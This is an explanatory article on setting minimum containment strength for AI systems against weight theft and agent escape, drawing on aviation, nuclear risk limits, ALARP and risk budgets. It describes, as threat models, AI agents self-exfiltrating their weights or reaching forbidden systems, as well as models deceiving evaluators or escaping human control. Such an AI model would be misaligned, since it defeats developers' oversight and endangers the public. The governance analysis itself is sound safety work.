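# How strong the containment of AI systems must be for a given maximum tolerable risk

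## What a minimum strength for containment means

Containment, in AI safety and security, means keeping an AI model where its developer put it. Thieves should not be able to steal a copy. If the model runs as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions, it should also be unable to act outside the environment its developer allows. No set of controls guarantees this, so a developer about to train or release a system, and any regulator who reviews the decision, must decide how good the controls need to be before a system with these capabilities may go ahead.

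A containment requirement can be checked only if it specifies a minimum strength, rather than just calling for "strong" containment. At least on paper, that minimum follows from how much risk someone is prepared to tolerate and how much harm the system's capabilities could do. This reasoning comes from older industries with dangerous equipment, such as nuclear power and aviation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) develops a version for AI.

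### Theft, escape and the neighbouring safeguards

Containment controls are the security measures that prevent theft of a model or keep an AI agent inside its permitted environment. A thief would take the file containing the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. Anyone with this file can run the model on their own hardware without doing the research behind it, which is why, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a theft could erase years of technological advantage.

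According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025, although intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. This is weak evidence that weights are secure, because a capable thief would try to leave no trace. The lack of recorded thefts also leaves analysts with little data for estimating how often the controls fail. The report describes security across the industry as uneven, with some developers committing to protect weights against cybercrime syndicates and their own insiders, and others making no public commitment.

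An agent can escape in two ways. It can copy its own weights to a machine its developer does not control, known as self-exfiltration, or it can reach accounts, networks or machines that were off limits while its weights stay where they are. Self-exfiltration has much the same result as theft, a working copy beyond the developer's reach, and European rules treat the two together. Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the most serious risks to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Code of Practice, which elaborates on the Act, applies the same duty to self-exfiltration. Campos and colleagues also count the confinement of agents as containment, along with isolated storage for weights, strict lists of permitted applications and programmes against insider threats.

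Containment covers both thieves and AI agents, but a developer needs a separate minimum strength for each. A thief starts outside, or as an employee with a badge, while an agent starts inside with whatever access its work requires. Security that would keep out a criminal gang may do very little to stop a program already running inside it with a network connection.

Two other kinds of safeguard are related to containment. Campos and colleagues use the term "deployment measures" for those that aim to stop people with permission to use the model from misusing it. These include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and checking who the customers are. The second kind, which they call "assurance processes", would supply evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities will not cause harm, for instance by reading its internal workings well enough to detect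 deception. They wrote that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

The three are separate, but they depend on one another, and mostly on containment. A filter on the developer's servers does nothing about a copy running elsewhere. Safeguards trained into the model are copied along with the weights, but a thief can then alter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights would carry risks like those of open-weight models, potentially with none of the mitigations. Assurance cannot replace containment either. Good evidence that a model will not try to escape may justify weaker containment of the agent, but it has no bearing on what a thief might retrain the model to do.

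### Risk before and after the controls

Risk here means the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, the definition Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. It leaves out benefits, which come in later, when someone decides how much risk is acceptable. A small chance of a disaster and a large chance of a nuisance can therefore be similar risks, though few people would feel the same about them.

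A guard fence illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a household has a large dog that bites, and keeps it in a fenced garden beside a public pavement. The inherent risk is the risk to passers-by without the fence, and the residual risk is the risk that remains with it. To estimate either, the owners need a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen, with a probability for each step: the dog clears the fence, somebody is walking past, the dog bites, and the bite is serious. The fence changes only the first probability. Even a higher fence would not protect a guest who comes in through the gate. That risk is part of the residual risk floor, the risk that stronger controls do not reduce, and AI systems have such a floor too.

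Suppose the owners adopt a rule that once the dog can jump one metre, the fence must be at least 1.8 metres high. The one metre is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that triggers a stronger requirement. The 1.8 metres is a control threshold, the measured level of protection that the owners must then have in place. The owners use jump height and fence height as proxies because they can't measure danger or safety directly.

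Campos and colleagues call the measurable stand-ins "key risk indicators" and "key control indicators". For an AI system, a risk indicator might be a score on a set of hacking tasks. A control indicator might be the success rate of the containment measures or, where nobody can define a continuous measure, a security level confirmed by an outside auditor. A risk model for the theft of an AI system would run from the break-in, through the thief's use of the system to find weaknesses in other people's software, to the eventual damage. Containment affects the break-in, but the severity of what follows depends heavily on what the system can do, so the required strength of containment depends on the system's capabilities.

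### Any two fix the third

The central claim in Campos and colleagues is that a maximum tolerable risk and a capability threshold together determine a minimum control threshold, and that, more generally, setting any two of the three determines the other. In symbols, let R(c, s) be the residual risk from a system of capability c behind controls of strength s. R goes up as c goes up and comes down as s goes up. If T is the maximum tolerable risk, the required strength is the smallest s for which

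R(c, s) ≤ T.

Given the dog and how much risk of a bite they will tolerate, the owners can work out how high to build the fence. If the fence is already built, they can use the same tolerance to work out how athletic a dog they may keep. If they already have both the dog and the fence, the level of risk is fixed, whether or not they have thought about it.

Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% per year. The security levels come from RAND, a research organisation, whose scale runs from SL1 to SL5 and ranks protection by the strongest attacker it should withstand. If the limit were 0.1% instead, level 3 might no longer be enough. Instead of strengthening security, the developer could keep level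 3 and stop development before the model reaches 60%.

Nobody knows the function R, and Campos and colleagues concede that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerable maximum. They suggest estimating the link between threshold and risk with structured surveys of experts, grounded in measurements. The experts might say, for example, which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete before it raised the probability of a criminal group getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A benchmark made of those tasks would have a real-world meaning that ordinary benchmarks lack, but it would still rest on expert guesses, even if the surveys made them more orderly.

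R also changes. If more criminals take up AI tools, or someone publishes software that gets better work out of the same model, the risk rises even if the model and its controls stay the same. This is why Campos and colleagues want developers to track such outside signals. Their statement that a minimum control threshold always exists is too strong. If the residual risk floor is higher than T, no value of s satisfies the inequality, and controls alone cannot make the system acceptable.

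So for now, the relation is more useful for identifying missing premises, such as an unstated risk tolerance, than for calculating a minimum strength. A developer that announces a capability threshold and matching controls has accepted some level of risk, but outsiders cannot judge that level unless the developer states it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria and found that all twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The policies tended to rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions to them.

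The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an association of leading developers, is consistent with this finding. It describes a common pattern in which a company first checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if so, judges whether safeguards reduce the risk enough to continue. For the second step, OpenAI's test was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk", and Amazon's was whether they "appropriately mitigate the risks". Neither test specifies a level of protection, and "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning until T has a value. The Forum explains that risk estimates for frontier AI are still mostly qualitative. That is true, but a company can say how much risk it would accept before it can measure how much it is taking.

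### When the controls are the given

Campos and colleagues remark that in practice developers often have to fit a system's capability to their controls, although the term "required strength" suggests that they choose controls to suit the capability. Few measures exist that limit the gravest risks from frontier AI, so the controls are more or less fixed, and capability is the main thing a developer can still vary. It is then more useful to ask how capable a system the developer may build behind the controls it already has.

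For containment, part of the reason is that some security improvements are slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly with coordinated effort, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. A developer planning a training run for next spring therefore has to treat its buildings and chips as fixed. This is also why Campos and colleagues want most of the work done in the planning phase, when the developer can roughly forecast which capability thresholds the new model will cross and still has time to act.

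A proposal from November 2026 has the same structure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for a shared measure of progress that could inform safety standards across companies. He proposed "common limits" on development that companies would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Monitoring is at most part of containment, but the same reasoning applies. Companies would take their current controls as given and hold back capability until those controls improved.

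### Limits on risk, capability and computing power

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three things such a limit can apply to, which are risk, capability and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A risk limit sets how likely a given harm may be. A capability limit sets what a model may be able to do before extra safety measures become necessary. A compute limit concerns only the size of the training run. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure and risk is the hardest, but compute is also the least closely tied to harm.

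Capability is an imperfect guide to risk, which also depends on factors such as how many malicious people want to use the model, how competent they are, how well society has prepared, and what controls the developer has in place. Two developers with identical models pose different risks if one has excellent security and the other has poor security. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was, which can make the thresholds stricter than the risk warrants.

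Compute is even further removed from risk, but developers know the figure early and can forecast it before training starts. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny and some precautionary security, never to decide whether a risky activity may proceed. The AI Act uses compute in roughly this way, treating general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk.

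Later events supported this caution. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had supported a Californian law that uses that threshold, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead. Lowering the threshold helps for a while, but if algorithms keep improving, equally capable models will eventually fall below the new one too.

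Pachocki's preferred measure, perplexity, falls somewhere between compute and capability. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code, so a model could gain dangerous skill at that stage without its perplexity changing. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out a simpler problem with comparing companies. Anthropic's models cut each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to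 any fixed limit than they are.

Direct limits on risk are still not the practical choice today. Koessler and colleagues consider them the ideal basis for deciding when a system needs more protection, but the estimates behind them are so poor that they think the limits should only inform that decision, at least until the estimates improve. They recommend that companies first set a risk limit, then use risk models to find the capabilities at which a system would exceed it and the safety measures that would prevent this, and base decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. Campos and colleagues recommend a similar process but are stricter: if a developer cannot reach the control threshold, development must stop until it can.

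## Setting the maximum tolerable risk

A developer can apply the inequality R(c, s) ≤ T only after someone sets T, which takes more than choosing a probability. A limit of "one in a million" also needs to specify the harm, how severe it must be to count, the period covered and who is exposed to the danger. The same system can pass or fail depending on these choices.

### What a limit has to specify

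A maximum tolerable risk can be set for deaths, injuries or financial losses, or for an event that tends to lead to them, such as a successful cyberattack. For containment, a natural choice is the theft of a model's weights. A company might, for example, accept no more than a 1% chance a year that anyone steals its weights. Koessler and colleagues observe that it is usually easier to estimate the probability of such events than of the deaths that may follow, but harder to say what probability is tolerable. The same 1% limit would apply to a model that can barely write an email and to one that can help engineer a virus, although stealing the second could do far more harm. A limit on theft would therefore have to tighten as models become more capable, while a limit on deaths could stay the same.

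Whoever sets the limit must also decide which harms to attribute to the model. Koessler and colleagues would apply at least the legal "but for" test, which counts a harm only if it would not have happened without the model. A limit might also cover only direct effects, such as the damage a criminal does with the model, but not the losses of workers whose jobs AI replaces. For harms that already occur without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes. They would state it in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

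The severity level in a risk limit specifies how large a harm must be for the limit to apply. Many regulators set one limit for the risk of a single person dying and another for accidents that kill a group at once, because a society may fear a hundred deaths in one afternoon more than a hundred spread over a year.

A limit on the probability of harm must also specify a time period. Risk is measured per flight hour in aviation and per reactor-year in nuclear power. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI because it fits the business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A terrorist who obtained a model this year might therefore do no harm within the twelve months. Risk also accumulates under an annual limit. A developer whose risk is exactly 1% a year has a 26% chance of causing the harm at least once in thirty years.

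A low average risk can hide a short period of high risk. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation issued for consultation, tells inspectors not to accept a period of heightened risk solely because the average over a longer period is low. An AI company might hide such a period if it switched off part of its monitoring for a week while moving hardware, then reported only its average risk for the year.

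Finally, whoever sets the limit has to decide whose risk it covers. ONR tolerates up to ten times as much risk for a worker as for a member of the public. US nuclear regulators limit the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and the risk to society within fifty miles. US oil and gas facilities face stricter limits on the risk they pose to places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may have to cover the whole world, because companies sell their services everywhere and a cyberattack can hit any connected system.

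### Expected loss, curves and scenarios

The most compact limit is a cap on expected loss, which is probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Campos and colleagues want AI regulation to eventually use such caps. Because severity is often hard to quantify, they would for now accept a limit that describes a harmful scenario in words and sets a numerical probability for it.

Other industries often use a curve instead. An F/N diagram plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people against N. A plant passes if its curve stays below the limit at every point. ONR has a stepped version that uses radiation dose in place of deaths. Its upper limit allows accidents that give someone off the site a dose of 1 to 10 millisieverts up to once in ten years, and accidents that give more than 1,000 millisieverts up to once in 10,000 years.

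These forms can disagree about which of two systems is worse. Suppose system A is an agent that sometimes gets out of its permitted environment and disrupts hospital computers, with a 1 in 10 chance each year of an incident that kills 20 people. System B is a model whose stolen weights could help somebody start an epidemic, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an incident that kills 100,000. Expected deaths are

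A: 0.1 × 20 = 2 a year

B: 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1 a year.

Under a cap of 1.5 expected deaths a year, A fails and B passes. The result reverses under a scenario limit that allows at most a one-in-a-million chance a year of an incident that kills over 50 people. A passes because its incidents never get that large, and B exceeds the limit tenfold. A company with money to strengthen only one set of controls would spend it on A under the cap and on B under the scenario limit.

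A curve that sets a maximum frequency for each number of deaths could rule out both A and B. If it allowed accidents with ten or more deaths at most once in 1,000 years and accidents with 10,000 or more at most once in ten million years, A would exceed the first limit and B the second. But someone would have to justify every point on the curve.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known numerical limit in any industry comes from aviation, and writers on AI often cite it. The limit is one occurrence per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 years of continuous flying. According to *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on aircraft systems, it applies to each "failure condition" that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The figure is an average. Engineers calculate it by dividing the number of times they expect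 the condition to occur over the working life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Campos and colleagues describe the limit as the frequency of catastrophic accidents that the FAA finds acceptable, but one aircraft can have many such conditions, and the FAA states outright that its values are not accident-rate goals.

The number came from rough estimates that British regulators made in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a rate of one per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. Checking this total for every aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share,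 one per billion flight hours.

The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Under the same guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is "extremely improbable". Applying the figure to AI without these rules would leave out part of the method.

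### The British nuclear limits

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), based its limits on the risks people already put up with. Hardly any large group of British workers ran a risk of death at work above about 1 in 1,000 a year, so HSE took that as the most a worker should have to tolerate. It judged that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times stricter, because they don't choose the risk and aren't paid for it. This gave 1 in 10,000 a year, which was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

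That figure is the highest annual risk of death that any member of the public should bear from any one large industrial plant, not the probability of an accident. A plant could have accidents more often than once in 10,000 years and still meet the limit if few of them killed people living nearby.

HSE also set a lower figure, 1 in a million a year, for a risk of death that is "broadly acceptable". This is roughly the risk of electrocution at home. Below this level, HSE thought it unreasonable to ask for further improvements that cost money, as long as existing precautions stayed in place. It also adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could broadly achieve it.

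ONR's 2026 draft keeps both main limits, applying 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year to any individual's risk of death from radiation in an accident. Because individual limits do not reflect how many people a single accident could kill, ONR adds separate limits for the risk of accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The upper limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower is 1 in ten million.

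### As low as reasonably practicable

The two figures divide risks into three regions. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Below the lower limit, the regulator does not intervene. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, uses the same three regions.

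HSE deliberately called the middle zone "tolerable". Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, whereas accepting it means taking it more or less as it is.

The word "grossly" makes the rule stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a further layer of security around a model's weights would cost $20 million a year and prevent $10 million of expected damage. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a regulator applying ALARP could still require it, since a cost of twice the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate. That threshold is open to dispute, and critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call ALARP vague and say it can encourage excessive caution and hold back innovation.

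Under ALARP, the required strength of containment would be only a minimum. A company that had just met it would still have to make every improvement whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This removes the incentive to stop at the minimum, which matters when nobody is sure that the minimum is set correctly.

Even the upper limit is less strict than the word "unacceptable" suggests. The law requires operators to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, but ONR's figures are not themselves legally binding. An old plant that exceeds an upper limit may keep running if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. An AI company could ask for the same treatment, but it would have a weaker case, because a nuclear regulator may be dealing with a reactor built decades ago to an earlier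 standard, whereas a developer planning a new model can still decide not to train it.

### Ways of arriving at the number

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from others. Koessler and colleagues, who reviewed limits in several industries, think this may explain why so many regulators use the same individual risk limit of one in a million a year. Regulators don't agree on a limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues report limits for acceptable risk that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, so a company could find a precedent for the limit it prefers. British authorities treat 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities treat one in a billion as unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels.

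HSE's method has the advantage of starting from behaviour, because it looks at the risks people already accept. Its weakness is that people don't judge risks by probability alone. HSE warned that two hazards with the same probability of death may not be equally tolerable, because people dread some hazards more than others and have more choice about some than others. People demand very low levels of risk when others impose it on them. Millions of people drive, but this is poor evidence that they would accept an equal risk from an AI company.

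A regulator can also try to weigh harm against benefit directly, though few have done so systematically. Shipping regulators did, by calculating how much benefit society should receive for each death it risks. They measured benefit by company revenue and took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need this kind of analysis, since its possible benefits may have no parallel in other industries, but revenue would miss many of them, including basic scientific advances. The analyst must also decide whether expensive controls justify a looser limit, and whether it is worse to block a safe system or to let through a dangerous one.

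Used alone, the method can justify risks that almost nobody would tolerate. If a system brought $10 billion of benefits a year and the analyst valued a life at $10 million, the benefits would offset 1,000 expected deaths a year. An upper limit on risk that no benefit can override, as in the ALARP scheme, prevents that result.

### Numbers proposed for AI

Few people have proposed actual limits for AI, and several of the figures in circulation are not limits. Campos and colleagues give two figures, but only as illustrations, so neither should be quoted as a recommendation. The first is a chance of no more than 10% a year that somebody uses a language model to damage critical infrastructure. This would be very lax as policy, because it allows a 65% chance of at least one such attack over ten years. The second is a hypothetical 1% a year for the risk of causing economic damages "below $500M".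 Taken literally, this would restrict small losses and leave large ones unrestricted. They presumably meant losses of at least about $500 million.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe a white paper from their centre at the University of California, Berkeley. It recommends thresholds for eight kinds of AI risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception. They want each threshold to include a safety margin for uncertainty. Such a threshold marks the point at which a dangerous scenario becomes possible, so it can work as a stopping rule without giving a probability of harm.

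Before the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he approved the test after putting the likelihood at slightly less than one in three million. People are citing this figure again, but it also circulates as three in a million, which is nine times higher, so anyone who uses it as a precedent should say which version they mean. PC Gamer's account shows that Compton found the estimate low enough, but not that he had set a limit beforehand. This matters because, as Koessler and colleagues argue, people who have already seen an estimate have a strong incentive to decide that it is acceptable.

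Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students have proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, an archived Guardian article, reports that Tegmark's calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. This figure is a forecast about a kind of system that does not exist yet. It would exceed any limit discussed here, but the proposal does not specify how low the constant should be.

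### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Recent legal definitions have the opposite gap, because they specify how severe the harm must be but not how likely it is allowed to be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice, covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm. These include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

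The definition specifies which risks a company has to manage, but not how low it has to keep them. "Foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched dangers, but one company could read it as permission to run a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident each year, and another as permission for 1 in a million. OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't publish a number for "acceptable".

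A clause such as "with a probability of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year" would turn the definition into a limit. But whoever added it would have to admit publicly that they would tolerate some chance of killing more than 50 people.

### Should the limit for extinction be zero?

Many people's first answer is that no probability of the worst outcome is tolerable. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates this intuition with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks the passenger whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger, two close family members and the driver. Any sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, AI developers have not asked most of the people whose lives are at stake.

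The case is even stronger for extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate or to improve the controls and try again. Every later generation would also be lost. If those future lives count, almost any positive probability of extinction produces an enormous expected loss.

The standard objection to a limit of zero is that zero risk is unattainable. HSE wrote that there is no such thing as "nil risk", at home or anywhere else. If T is zero, any system with even one remote path to catastrophe fails, however strong its containment, so the limit amounts to a ban on building the system. Applied consistently, it would also rule out some biological research and many other activities. A zero limit gives no guidance when every option carries some risk, which would be the case if stopping AI meant losing a defence against pandemics.

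This reply refutes zero risk as a containment standard, but it doesn't refute the ban. A taxi passenger who refuses the jump hasn't promised never to ride in a car, and someone can likewise reasonably hold that nobody should build certain systems at present. But they must argue that the danger is large enough and the benefit small enough, or that the benefit can wait. Pointing out that the risk is above zero isn't enough, because that is true of nearly everything.

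Engineers have replaced "never" with requirements that an inspector can check. ONR asks operators to show that accidents with a large or early release of radioactivity are "practically eliminated", meaning either physically impossible or extremely unlikely with a high degree of confidence. The FAA asks that a catastrophic failure be so improbable that nobody expects one during the whole working life of a type of aircraft, and forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. An equivalent rule for AI might be that no single stolen password or misconfigured firewall should be enough to release a model that could cause a global catastrophe. An assessor could check whether a company meets such a rule without knowing the probability of extinction to within a factor of a thousand.

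The nuclear precedent gives a numerical limit, but one that is close to useless. ONR's upper limit for accidents with 100 or more deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8.2 billion deaths is about one in eight trillion a year. That scaling is a common assumption, but no regulator designed it for this purpose. Nobody could show that an AI system meets such a limit, so in practice it would lead to the same decision as a limit of zero, at least until the evidence improves enormously. Whether the limit should be zero therefore matters less than the heated debate about it suggests.

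### Who should choose

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set limits for AI. Campos and colleagues agree, and add that regulators should use a democratic process. Newman and colleagues would also include academics and civil society. They compare AI with food and medicines, where the law doesn't let manufacturers be the only judges of safety. The common argument is that a company profits from a risky system while other people bear much of the danger, so the company will tend to find the danger tolerable.

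HSE accepted the objection that how much risk to tolerate is a political question, on which no regulator has special knowledge. The question involves the value of a life, the claims of future generations, and the fairness of exposing one group to risk for another's benefit. HSE gave the example of a dam, which endangers the people just below it and supplies people further away. It concluded that society should settle such questions as it settles other large redistributions of benefits and costs, through public discussion, representative institutions and the courts. Experts owe the people who bear the risk the best available technical advice, but they shouldn't make the final judgement alone.

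Public scrutiny helped shape the British limits. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could respond. HSE did so, invited comments and published them. A later inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, examined the guidelines closely, and its inspector, Michael Barnes, argued for a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry as a whole but adopted his figure as its benchmark for new nuclear stations.

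Consultation also has limits. When HSE extended the scheme beyond nuclear power in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, it received just over 150 responses, many of them from organisations replying on behalf of several interested parties. The responses provided useful criticism, but they hardly show that the population consented. The problem is greater with AI, because a model stolen in California could harm people in Lagos, and no national regulator is accountable to everyone who might be harmed.

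Despite these problems, stating a limit is better than leaving it unstated. Campos and colleagues suggest that until regulators act, developers should publish a limit, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. A company's limit would lack democratic authority, but critics would have a specific figure to dispute.

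### Current forecasts beside the limits

The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had drawn over 110 million views, and that millions of people had learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Such estimates often lack a time frame or a definition of catastrophe, so they are hard to compare with a maximum tolerable risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) added that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

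The same week, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard with more precise forecasts, which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. The Institute had put a similar question to a panel of experts in May and June. The first column of figures below comes from the Institute. The other columns follow from the first if the risk is spread evenly over the period and the catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, the minimum that counts.

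| Forecast | Probability of AI catastrophe | Average per year | One person's risk of death per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, next 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI models, by end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.11% | 1 in 9,000 |
| AI models, by end of 2050 | 6% | 0.25% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Experts, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.07% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Experts, by 2050 | 2% | 0.08% | 1 in 12,000 |

The experts' forecasts fall within the British individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, while the models' longer forecasts slightly exceed it. These results reflect the limit's design more than the risk from AI. HSE wrote the limit for people who live near a factory or a power station. It treats deaths that occur one at a time the same as 800 million deaths at once, so even a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of human extinction would just meet it.

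The result is very different under ONR's limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people. Every forecast in the table exceeds that limit, the lowest by a factor of 10 and the highest by about 250. The forecast event would also be millions of times deadlier than an accident that kills 100 people.

The forecasts are uncertain. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The Institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched the best human forecasters on its benchmark, but no human or AI forecaster has a track record on global catastrophes. Some insiders give much higher estimates. The Institute cites one of 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and describes it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Spread over thirty years, that is about a 1% risk of death each year for everyone alive, a level HSE once illustrated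 with five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend.

However, the excess over ONR's limit does not measure how much stronger containment must become. The forecasts already account for the controls that forecasters expect people to use, and they include catastrophes in which nobody stole a model and no agent escaped. ONR's limit also applies to one site, while the forecasts cover every AI system in the world. A developer cannot compare its system with that total until somebody decides what share of the tolerable risk one developer may create.

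## Dividing the tolerable risk among hazards, developers and years

Suppose a government will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe of some stated size. If five companies each build a system that only just meets this limit, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 5 in 10,000, even though every company has complied. A single company can also exceed the limit if it applies the whole limit separately to theft of its model, escape by an agent, and misuse by customers. Somebody has to divide the limit among companies and hazards before a developer can use it to decide how strong a particular control must be.

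Koessler and colleagues give the general rule that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period, because it then covers a smaller part of the overall risk.

### Risk as a budget

A risk budget is a share of the maximum tolerable risk assigned to one hazard, system, developer or period. Campos and colleagues suggest that a developer treat its risk tolerance as a budget to divide among the capabilities it develops. A company that wants to focus on coding might assign more of the budget to cyberattacks, which better coding makes more likely, and would then have less left for biological weapons. Experts would advise on the split, considering each capability's expected benefits, the company's strategy and the model's intended focus.

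Under a fixed risk budget, a company can't relax one limit without tightening another. Campos and colleagues describe this budget for a single developer, but they define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so someone first has to divide that total among developers.

### A worked example

Take the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 100 in a million. Suppose a regulator sets half of it aside for hazards that nobody has modelled and splits the rest equally among five developers, so that each gets 10 in a million. Each developer then splits its share equally among four hazards: attacks on infrastructure with a stolen model, biological weapons made with a stolen model, an agent that escapes, and misuse by customers. The share for each hazard is

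100 × ½ ÷ 5 ÷ 4 = 2.5 in a million a year.

This is the T in the inequality R(c, s) ≤ T for that hazard, and it is one fortieth of the limit for society. For the first two hazards, T limits the catastrophes that follow a theft, not the thefts themselves.

The example treats the hazards as separate, but real ones overlap. The probability that at least one of two events happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

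Suppose the first two hazards always happened together, because the same gang would use a stolen model for both. Each developer would then face three distinct events instead of four and could allow a probability of 3.3 in a million for each. A developer that ignores the overlap errs on the safe side, since adding probabilities can only overstate the chance that something goes wrong.

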